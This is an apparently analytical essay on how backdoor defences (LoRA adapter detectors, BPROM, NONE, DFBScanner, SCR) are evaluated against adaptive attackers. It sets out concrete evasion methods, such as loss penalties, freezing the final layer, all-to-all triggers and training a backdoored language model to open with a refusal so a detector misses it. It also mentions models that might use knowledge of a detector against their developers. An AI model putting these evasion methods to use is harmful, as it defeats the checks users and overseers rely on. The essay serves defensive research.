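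E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 0.6 if the singular values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and 0.3 if they are 3, 3, 2 and 2. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it links a simple trigger to a simple response. They trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families.

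The classifier then labelled all 100 test adapters correctly in every family. Only half of these were poisoned, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poison rates as those in the training set. Lelle's weight statistic was also perfect on a small model but not on a larger one.

An attacker who has read the paper can compute the same 20 numbers before uploading anything. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could add a penalty during training that spreads the malicious change over more directions or matrices. They expect this to weaken the backdoor somewhat, but did not test it, and they call robustness to adaptive attacks an open problem. The attacker could also try training the backdoor into layers that the detector doesn't read. The 100% therefore applies only to suppliers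 who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

### Adaptive tests that hardly adapt

A section headed "Adaptive attack" can contain attacks that make little use of the defence's design. One example is in *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents BPROM, a defence that checks a trained image classifier for backdoors using only its answers to queries. BPROM shrinks pictures from an unrelated dataset, surrounds each one with a border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border until the classifier classifies the pictures as accurately as possible. Huang and colleagues found that backdoored classifiers are harder to reuse this way. They attribute this to the attacker's target class, which comes to share a boundary with every other class inside the model.

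BPROM scored a perfect 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against all eight attacks in the main comparison; guessing would score 0.5. Huang and colleagues say it is unknown how an attacker could add a loss term that hides the effect BPROM measures, so their adaptive test used two existing kinds of attack.

The BPROM paper tested its detector against BadNets at poison rates from 10% down to 0.2%. BPROM scored 1 at every rate, though at 0.2% the trigger worked only 70.9% of the time. The paper also tested clean-label poisoning, on the reasoning that it might disturb the boundaries between classes less. This choice takes some account of how BPROM works, and detection was no longer perfect. But both clean-label attacks were several years old, and nobody had tuned them against BPROM.

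The low-rate test also used the wrong attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues vary the poison rate of Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture:

| Poison rate | Attack success | BPROM's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 0.933 |
| 5% | 99.6% | 0.607 |

An attacker who chose Blended and lowered the poison rate to 5% would nearly escape detection on CIFAR-10 and lose almost no attack success. Huang and colleagues present these figures as a study of BPROM's settings and describe its performance as stable, with minor fluctuations. If they had run the adaptive test with Blended as well as BadNets, they would have reached a very different conclusion about low poison rates.

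The BPROM paper also acknowledges that the method struggles with all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger sends each class to a different wrong label, such as the next one on the list. An attacker who reads this can choose that kind of backdoor. A supplier might also evade BPROM by repeatedly testing against it, without knowing which term to add to the loss.

### NONE, ABL and the attacker's access

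Other papers test an attacker with more access than their threat model allows. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proposes an in-training defence called NONE and assumes an attacker who can poison the data but has no control over the training algorithm, code or hardware.

NONE relies on the geometry of pixel triggers. A trigger sets certain pixels to fixed values, so all triggered pictures lie on one hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of all possible pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that a network must behave unusually linearly to give that whole surface one label. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a neuron behaves linearly if its input is almost always positive, so NONE looks for neurons like this during training. It removes the examples that produce unusual values in them, resets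 the neurons and continues training.

The NONE defence cut the success rates of six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 from at least 83% to at most 2.1%. It lowered clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are hard under their threat model because the attacker can't directly control training. They therefore give the attacker that control. The attacker fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data with the loss

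L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̃), y_t) + α Σᵢ (Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(x̃))²

where x is a clean picture, x̃ the same picture with the trigger, y_t the attacker's label, and Iᵢ the values inside layer i. The last term makes the network process clean and triggered pictures alike, and α sets how much it counts. The defender then receives the backdoored model together with the training data, and uses NONE to try to remove the backdoor.

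| α | Clean accuracy: before → after NONE | Attack success: before → after NONE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90.06% → 88.48% | 100.00% → 67.89% |
| 0.001 | 89.53% → 87.92% | 99.97% → 76.78% |
| 0.01 | 89.03% → 86.50% | 99.91% → 86.20% |
| 0.1 | 88.72% → 85.71% | 99.98% → 94.92% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that NONE "does not always achieve good defense against adaptive attacks". That wording understates the problem, because the backdoor survived at least two-thirds of the time at every setting. The attacker lost only 1.3 points of clean accuracy when α rose from its lowest value to its highest.

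Two changes could explain these failures. The attacker added a term to the loss, and NONE had to repair a model that already contained a backdoor, whereas it normally controls training from the start. A run with α at zero would have separated the two effects, but the table doesn't include one. Attack success after NONE rises steadily with α, so the added term helps the attacker, but some of the 67.89% success rate at the lowest α may come from starting with a backdoored model.

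The test is a useful warning to anyone who wants to clean a downloaded model with NONE, but it provides little evidence about the attacker in the paper's threat model, who contributes poisoned data.

Earlier in the paper, Wang and colleagues had already shown that such a contributor can adapt, by attacking a rival in-training defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). ABL relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so they looked for a backdoor that a model would learn slowly, and chose an all-to-all attack with a low poison rate. In this attack, the attacker's label is the class after the real one, so the model can't learn the backdoor before it has learned the ordinary task. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 93.93% of the time against a model trained with ABL.

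This attack targeted the assumption ABL depends on by changing only pictures and labels, without access to the training code. That makes it hard to accept that a data-only attacker could do little against NONE. Qi, Xie and colleagues also changed a model's internal representations with poisoned data alone.

A contributor trying to evade NONE might start with an all-to-all attack. NONE looks for poisoned examples using only the most suspicious neurons in each layer. When it used the top 10% of neurons, an all-to-all attack succeeded 1.04% of the time. With the top 30%, the attack succeeded 41.07% of the time, and with all neurons, 71.78%. An ordinary attack with one target label succeeded about 1% of the time at every setting. Wang and colleagues chose 10% as the default after seeing these results, so they had tuned NONE to this attack. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack would not know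 which setting to choose.

### A tailored attack on DFBScanner

The most informative papers test their own assumption against an attacker with the access their threat model grants. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which introduces DFBScanner, a detector for trained image classifiers. Their attacker can poison the data, control the training process and upload the resulting model, or change a model's stored weights while it is in use.

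DFBScanner reads only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. Backdoor training often gives the target class unusual weights or an unusually large bias (a constant added to its score) so that the network assigns triggered pictures to that class. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics of the weights and biases and compares them with the pattern in clean models, which takes about a millisecond per model.

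In the comparison with other detectors, Yu and colleagues' detector found 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it found a similar share of the backdoored models but wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues report the lower false-alarm rate in their abstract.

They then designed two attacks against it. The first adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps every class's weights and bias close to the average. In the second, the attacker trains a clean model, freezes its final layer, and trains the backdoor into the rest of the network, so the layer that DFBScanner reads is the same as in a clean model. The decreases in the table are in percentage points.

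| Dataset | Attack | Backdoored models found | Cost in clean accuracy | Cost in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary attacks | 88.33% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty | 65.0% | 1.44 | 2.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen layer | 11.7% | 2.73 | 9.38 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary attacks | 99.03% | – | – |
| Traffic signs | Penalty | 56.7% | 1.24 | 2.19 |
| Traffic signs | Frozen layer | 2.5% | 2.25 | 7.92 |

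On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner wrongly flagged 6.06% of clean models in the same test, so its alarms revealed little about the frozen-layer models. Yu and colleagues stress that evading detection this way weakens the backdoor. But most of the models in their benchmark had attack success above 90%, and many attackers would accept losing eight or nine points to avoid detection.

Yu and colleagues admit that an attacker with full knowledge of DFBScanner can easily evade it. They suggest also inspecting earlier layers, but that change would need its own adaptive test. A platform can still use DFBScanner to catch careless attackers with little effort, and it knows from this test which attackers will get through. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume a similar supplier but report no comparable figure.

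### Why scores from different threat models can't be ranked together

Recent defences that screen data or control training usually assume a much weaker attacker. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious contributor who can alter some of the training images and, where the attack requires it, their labels. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* allows the attacker to alter the whole dataset before releasing it, but excludes attacks that require control of training. Both papers also consider an attacker who knows about the defence but has the same limits.

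Both defences use the developer's control of training. SCR trains a model on the suspect data, then tries to reconstruct the model's features for each picture from its features for trusted pictures in the same class. If the features of many pictures in a class differ from their reconstructions in the same direction, SCR treats those pictures as poisoned. Trapping and Removing, the defence in Decoy Shortcuts, adds a small side branch to the network. The branch tends to learn the backdoor first because a trigger is simpler than a real object. The developer deletes the branch after training.

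| Defence | What the attacker can change | What the defender uses | What the main score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping and Removing | The training data | Control of training, no trusted examples | Triggered inputs that still succeed |
| SCR | Some pictures and labels | The data, control of training, trusted examples | Poisoned examples found |
| BPROM | The training data | Queries to the finished model, some clean pictures | Separation of backdoored from clean models |
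| DFBScanner | Data, training process and stored weights | Final-layer weights, usually reference models | Backdoored models found |
| LoRA detector | The adapter it supplies | Adapter weights, labelled reference adapters | Adapters classified correctly |

SCR's average detection rate is above 99.5% on each of three datasets, and DFBScanner's overall rate is about 97%. These rates aren't directly comparable, partly because SCR detects poisoned pictures and DFBScanner detects backdoored models. If SCR finds 99.5% of 500 poisoned pictures, the two or three it misses are usually too few to plant a backdoor. If DFBScanner finds 97% of 1,000 backdoored models, it misses 30, each with a working backdoor.

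False alarms also affect developers and platforms differently. SCR wrongly flags fewer than 2% of clean examples, so a developer with 50,000 pictures might lose up to 1,000 good ones. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy after retraining stayed within 0.3 points of what perfect filtering would give. For a platform, however, each false alarm means accusing an honest supplier. If ten of 10,000 uploaded models had backdoors, DFBScanner would produce about ten correct alarms and 419 false ones at its 4.19% false-alarm rate on the larger benchmark.

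The defences also need different resources. In its main tests, SCR uses 30 trusted pictures per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for a dataset with 200 classes. Trapping and Removing needs no trusted pictures. DFBScanner needs no pictures at all, but Yu and colleagues set its thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models that they trained themselves.

Even two defences against poisoned data can assume attackers with different goals. SCR's threat model covers only backdoors with a single target label. It measures the shared shift U in each class and flags a class only if

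(U − median of U over all classes) / (median distance from that median)

exceeds 10. If an attacker targeted every class, the median would rise as well, and perhaps no class would stand out. All-to-all attacks, which defeated ABL and cause trouble for BPROM, are therefore outside SCR's claims. DFBScanner detected all 120 of the all-to-all models in its tests.

The attacker's access makes the biggest difference. The frozen-layer attack evades DFBScanner almost completely, but it doesn't apply to SCR, which assumes an attacker who only contributes pictures and so can't freeze layers. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can't use SCR, so even a detector with a known weakness may be the better choice for them.

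A developer who trains on contributed pictures could run SCR on the data and DFBScanner on the finished model. If the training code has not been tampered with, DFBScanner's results against ordinary data poisoning are a better guide than its results against a frozen layer. The data-poisoning results still don't show how well it would detect an attack by a contributor who designs poisoned pictures to leave the final layer looking normal, because both of Yu and colleagues' tailored attacks require control of training.

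## Arguments for and against leaving adaptive attacks out

About two in five of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues read do not consider an adaptive attacker. Researchers give several reasons for excluding such attackers or limiting what they can do, but most of these reasons hold only for some attackers.

### The attacker's access

The simplest reason to leave adaptive attacks out is that the attacker can't control the part of training they would need to change. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) introduces DBD, a defence that starts by training on the pictures without their labels, so that false labels can't teach the model to group triggered pictures together. Interfering with this stage would be the most direct way to defeat DBD, but the paper excludes such attacks because it assumes the attacker only supplies a dataset.

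Survey evidence suggests that outsiders rarely have much access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible, and only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs. A backdoor attacker needs both. Researchers often assume far more access. Of 32 backdoor papers compared with the survey, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data.

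But these figures describe access to the final dataset. Of the respondents who said their training data was not accessible, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where a contributor could have altered it earlier. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, so they depended on a supplier however well they protected their own data. The figures also leave out employees.

An attacker with limited access can still adapt, though in fewer ways. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tests an adaptive attacker who can change only the data. The defence, ASD, separates poisoned from clean examples by how much the model's loss on them falls at a late stage. The attacker knows this, has the whole dataset and knows the model's architecture. They train their own clean model and use it to create a trigger designed to make the two groups harder to separate.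 The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with ASD.

The DBD paper includes a similar test, in which the attacker optimises the trigger without touching the training process, and DBD withstood it. Qi and colleagues' attacks also used only data, and they defeated other defences. An attacker's lack of access to the training process therefore justifies limiting the adaptive attack to poisoned data, but not omitting the test. It also doesn't justify testing a more powerful attacker instead, as Wang and colleagues did with NONE, because the result doesn't show what a data contributor could do.

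### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker also can't adapt to a defence they don't know about. The DBD paper adopts the "classical defense setting", in which attackers have no information about the defence. This assumption is plausible for some contributors. A developer may choose its filters in private after the poisoned data is online, and the training run depends on random numbers that nobody could have predicted. The paper suggests that its adaptive attack failed because of this randomness. The attacker had optimised the trigger on one trained network, and the trigger was much less effective when the defender trained a new network from a different random start.

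Cryptographers have long rejected secrecy of this kind as a basis for security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle makes practical sense because many people have to know the method, so it is likely to leak, and a leaked method is harder to replace than a key.

Researchers publish their backdoor defences, often with code, so hiding which detector is in use gives little protection against a supplier. If only a few detectors are likely, the supplier can test against all of them.

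Secrecy also makes a defence harder to evaluate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies have protected users with complex and partly secret defences, but warn that outsiders can't test such defences rigorously. They also warn that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

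Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep a key secret, so researchers don't have to assume that the attacker knows everything. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, the defender fine-tunes a reference model until it closely matches the suspect model on ordinary prompts. The attacker controls the suspect model's data, loss and optimisation, and knows the defender's method, but doesn't know which prompts the defender will use or the random seed for the fine-tuning.

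The defender's reference model doesn't exist yet when the attacker trains the suspect model. The attacker therefore uses the model that the defender will start from as a substitute, and minimises

L_backdoor + λ E Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where L_backdoor is the loss for planting the backdoor, h(x) the suspect model's internal activations on a prompt x, and h₀(x) those of the substitute. The sum runs over the layers, E averages over prompts chosen by the attacker, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

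A secret prompt or seed protects the defender only if the attack depends on knowing it. If a backdoored model gets past the detector with almost any seed, hiding the seed makes no difference. Researchers can check this by designing the attack with one set of seeds and prompts and testing it with another.

Release dates can also justify assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defense. A supplier who released a model in 2024 can't have tested it against a detector published in 2026. Results against non-adaptive attacks are therefore relevant to models released before the detector, and a public model hub has good reason to rescan its existing uploads whenever a new detector appears.

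### How real attackers behave

Even attackers who could adapt may not bother. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against AI systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the attacks academics study. Many of those attacks use a model's gradients to calculate how to change an input.

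In the slides for a 2023 talk on this work, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They also studied about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

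They conclude that threat models should take costs into account, that defenders should prioritise the most likely attacks, and that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable because such attackers are more common. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar view after reviewing supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It points out, among other problems, that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice and that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

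This is a good argument for using a detector despite a known weakness, but a much weaker one for not measuring that weakness, because a defender weighing the trade-offs has to know how easily an attacker could get past the detector.

Evidence from phishing also has little bearing on backdoors. A security company sees thousands of phishing pages and can learn from the ones that get through, but an untriggered backdoor could remain in a widely used model for years without the defender learning that the defence had failed.

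Incident databases would probably miss such a backdoor too. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine databases and found that most rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations. The paper's own definition of an AI security incident requires harm, which excludes a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Apruzzese and colleagues give "We cannot prove it (yet)" as their final answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

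Simple attacks can also be adaptive. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both teams tailored their pages to the detector using only their knowledge of the subject, without gradients.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, call adaptive attacks on their defence "costly", because in practice the attacker has to discover the defence first. The defence protects image classifiers from attackers who make many small changes to a picture and keep those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It slightly alters the classifier's reported scores, which leads the search in the wrong direction. After 100 queries, a standard attack reduced accuracy to 39.38% without the defence but only to 81.36%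 with it. The most effective adaptive attack searched in the opposite direction and reduced accuracy to 57.31%.

Adapting to the defence was easy, even if discovering it might have been hard. Chen and colleagues also tested a second version, which changes the scores more smoothly, and it kept accuracy above 76% against the same attacks. The adaptive test therefore showed them which version was safer. However, these attacks targeted finished models, where a new attempt takes only a few more queries.

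Evading a backdoor defence can be easy too. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Its designers had shown that it worked against a backdoor with sunglasses as the trigger. Veldanda and Garg trained the same kind of backdoor but changed settings such as the learning rate, and the trigger still worked 95.97% of the time after fine-pruning.

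Whether adapting is worth the trouble depends on the defence as well as the attacker. If a backdoor that gets through is worth V to the attacker, adapting pays when

(p_a − p₀) V > C

where p₀ is the chance that an ordinary attack gets through, p_a the chance that an adaptive one does, and C the extra cost of adapting. On CIFAR-10, 11.7% of ordinary backdoored models got past DFBScanner, compared with 88.3% of those with a frozen final layer. If V is $100,000, adapting pays at any cost below $76,600, ignoring the slightly weaker backdoor. A defence that stops more ordinary attacks lowers p₀, which increases the reward for adapting.

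Researchers rarely estimate C. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences of this kind at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the human effort. Attackers who plant backdoors may also be willing to spend more than phishing criminals, since Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers.

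### What a failed attack proves

Nobody can test every adaptive attack, so one failed attack may seem to prove little about a defense. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a paper on how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) call it intractable to list all possible attacks.

An adaptive test can even lead readers to trust a defence more than they should. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on 13 defences, almost all of which had already passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Many designers had reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

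However, a failed attack still provides some evidence, and how much depends on how hard the researchers tried. Suppose a share p of defences are strong, meaning that no attack within the threat model defeats them, and that the researchers would break a weak one with probability d. After they fail, the chance that the defence is strong is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If p is 50% and d is 60%, the chance rises from 50% to 71%. If the researchers made only a token attempt and d is 10%, it rises to just 53%. Readers can estimate d only if the paper reports what the researchers tried and how much work they put in.

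*Probe before You Talk* shows how defenders can learn from a successful attack. Its detector checks whether a user's input stops the model from refusing a harmful request. One adaptive attack defeated the detector, which read only the start of each answer, by training the model to begin its triggered answers with a refusal. When the detector read 50 tokens, its score recovered to 96.08%, and the paper concludes that the method resists this attack. But an attacker who knows the new length could train a longer refusal, so the improved detector needs a new test. The experiment still shows that users should not run the detector with the shorter setting.

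Veldanda and Garg call a defence "incomplete unless it contends with the broadest possible class of attacks". No set of experiments can meet this standard literally, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the attack. In practice, Veldanda and Garg ask only that researchers make "a reasonable attempt" to anticipate attacks, especially when a defence depends on a strong assumption.

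The detector ABS relies on the assumption that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. Veldanda and Garg trained a backdoor that needs both a yellow triangle and a red square in the picture, and ABS failed to detect it. They found this attack by examining ABS's assumption, without an exhaustive search.

### Language models

Adaptive tests are harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker's success against an image classifier is easy to define and count, whereas researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. A defence that blocks every answer the same model would classify as harmful automatically gets a perfect score.

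Adaptive attacks are also hard to develop because a later training stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. Researchers have no good method for calculating the most effective poisoned text. One training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't afford to train many variations, or even a clean model for comparison.

These problems explain why researchers run fewer adaptive tests, but they don't make every attacker less likely to succeed. An attacker who contributes content to the web faces much the same difficulties as researchers, but a supplier who fine-tunes an existing model or trains an adapter avoids the expense of training from scratch. Researchers can afford to imitate that supplier. They can also train smaller models from scratch for some experiments, as in Souly and colleagues' study of poisoned documents. A paper that tests only small models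 can still be useful if it states their size in its claim.

### Fixed attacks and early research

If researchers design a different attack for each defence, the results partly measure how good they were at attacking it. A fixed set of attacks avoids this. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) excludes adaptive attacks so that it can study how sensitive defences are to the dataset, the task, the model's architecture and their own settings. A defence that fails when only the dataset changes has a serious problem even if no attacker knows about it.

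Fixed tests also let many teams compete on the same models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to detect and remove backdoors. The programme had a public leaderboard, hosted by NIST, and released datasets that researchers around the world used to develop new methods.

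But the ranking of defenses depends on which attacks are in the set. Veldanda and Garg compared STRIP, which filters a model's inputs, with Neural Cleanse, which they used to repair the model. When the trigger was a Post-it note on a traffic sign, STRIP let through all the triggered pictures, but the trigger worked only 12.39% of the time after Neural Cleanse. When the trigger was sunglasses on a face, STRIP let through 10.34% of the triggered pictures, but the trigger still worked 38.09% of the time after Neural Cleanse, even though they had given Neural Cleanse the attacker's target label.

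A fixed set of attacks can also leave out a whole kind of attack. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, note that the TrojAI leaderboard contains no semantic backdoors, whose trigger is something natural, such as a green car. A detector's high rank there doesn't show that it would find a semantic backdoor.

Fixed attacks are a sensible place to start for an early paper about a new idea. If a defense can't stop BadNets, there is no need to design a better attack to test it. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge the work accordingly. A non-adaptive test can support a paper about how backdoors change a model's weights, but not advice that a public hub rely on a detector, because the people who supply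 the hub's models can read the paper.

Researchers can use both fixed and adaptive tests, comparing defences on a fixed set of attacks and then designing at least one attack against their own defence. This has become normal in research on adversarial examples. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

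### Flaws that nobody planted

Some researchers study backdoors because they resemble flaws that arise by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which a model develops by learning a misleading shortcut, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass. They found that some methods for detecting planted backdoors can also help find and fix these flaws. Nobody designs an accidental flaw to evade a detector, so an adaptive attack would be a poor model of one.

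This is the best reason for leaving adaptive attacks out, if the claim covers only accidental flaws. Researchers must still show that their planted backdoors resemble natural ones, since a detector that finds small yellow squares may miss a model's dependence on grass. Reese and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit natural trojans just like planted ones. An attacker could run the detector on a model and look for shortcuts the detector missed.

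Accidental flaws can also become harder to detect, even when there is no attacker. If a developer trains a model to score well on a detector, the training may hide a flaw instead of removing it.

The argument fails if the researcher is studying models that might work against their developers. Anthropic's experiment with backdoors that survived safety training was partly a study of this possibility, and it used planted backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive behaviour that could arise during training. Shi and colleagues note that in the worst case the adversary could be the model itself. Such a model's training data might include a description of the detector, so researchers should test whether the model could use that information.

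### Exclusions for each of the four attackers

The same exclusion can be reasonable for a contributor to a public dataset and unreasonable for a supplier.

| Attacker | What a test can leave out | What it should include |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a public data source | Changes to the loss or weights, and feedback from the real training run | Triggers, labels and poison rates chosen after running the published defence on a substitute model |
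| Maintainer of a training library | Adjustments during the run, if the code can't send information out | Loss terms designed to evade published detectors |
| Supplier of a finished model | The recipient's private test inputs, seeds and later training | Full control of training, and repeated attempts against the published detector |
| Employee of the developer | Only what permissions and independent checks actually prevent | Knowledge of private defences, and whatever changes the job allows |

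For contributors, the tests of ASD and DBD are close to what the table recommends. They give the attacker the model's architecture, which a real contributor would often have to guess, so a failed attack is more reassuring. A successful attack may depend on that knowledge, so researchers should repeat it with a different substitute model before concluding that a contributor could do the same. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* distinguishes an ordinary attacker, who knows only the dataset, from an adaptive attacker, who knows more.

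Keeping a defense secret protects a developer more from data contributors than from the other attackers, because contributors must choose their data before the defense is applied. But if the developer uses a popular filter with its default settings, a test should assume that the contributor knows both the filter and the settings.

Most exclusions of adaptive attacks are unjustified when the attacker is a supplier, including Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' assumption that the supplier of a LoRA adapter doesn't adapt to their detector. A test that includes adaptive attacks can still respect the real limits on such a supplier. According to Lelle, the supplier can't change the base model, alter the software that the recipient runs it with, or insert text into a particular recipient's prompts. If the recipient also has private test inputs, the supplier has to design a backdoor that evades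 the detector without seeing them.

Berta and colleagues show how to test a supplier who trains models for paying customers. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and gives the provider a dataset and training instructions. It also trains fewer than 30 clean and backdoored models of its own, and checks whether the provider's model is unusually far from the clean ones. Their threat model includes a provider who adapts to avoid detection. The authority's identity must stay secret, much like a key, because a provider who recognised the authority could train an honest model for it alone.

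An employee may know the private filters, test inputs and random seeds. Adaptive attacks therefore can't be excluded on the grounds that the attacker doesn't know the defense, unless the developer keeps this information from the people it is testing. For instance, an outside auditor could choose new test inputs after the developer has fixed the model's weights. Any claim that depends on this arrangement should include it as a condition, because the result would not apply to an employee who could see the auditor's inputs or replace the model afterwards.

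### Rewriting "detects 99% of backdoors"

Suppose a new detector for image classifiers finds 198 of 200 backdoored models and wrongly flags 4 of 200 clean ones. Its designers write that it "detects 99% of backdoors". The figure is correct, but they don't say who planted the backdoors or whether the attackers knew about the detector.

Suppose the designers also ran an adaptive test. A more accurate version of their claim would be:

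The detector found 198 of 200 image classifiers with backdoors from four published attacks, and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 clean classifiers. These attacks used poisoned data and did not take the detector into account. In a further test, the attacker was a supplier who controlled all training and had the detector's code, but not the 500 private pictures it uses. Two attacks designed for this supplier produced 60 backdoored classifiers, whose triggers worked 91% of the time. The detector found 21 of the 60, or 35%. Two researchers spent three weeks and 400 hours of processor time on the adaptive attacks, and tried three other approaches that did not help the attacker. They did not test a data contributor who knows about the detector.

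The attacker's access and knowledge determine who can use each figure. A developer who trains on public data can use the 99% as an estimate for careless contributors, but has no figure for contributors who know the detector. A public hub has to take the 35% seriously, because its suppliers can do everything the attacker in that test did.

Naming the four attacks tested keeps readers from applying the 99% detection rate to other kinds of backdoor. Even for those four attacks, 198 detections out of 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 96% to 99.7%.

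The 35% comes from only three weeks of work. A supplier with more time might find a better attack, so the hub should treat 35% as a rough upper limit on what the detector would catch in the worst case. If the adaptive attacks had all failed, knowing that they were the result of three weeks of work would have helped readers judge how much confidence to place in that failure.

Designers who ran no adaptive test can still make an accurate claim, such as "The detector found 198 of 200 image classifiers with backdoors from four published attacks. We have not tested it against an attacker who knows how it works."
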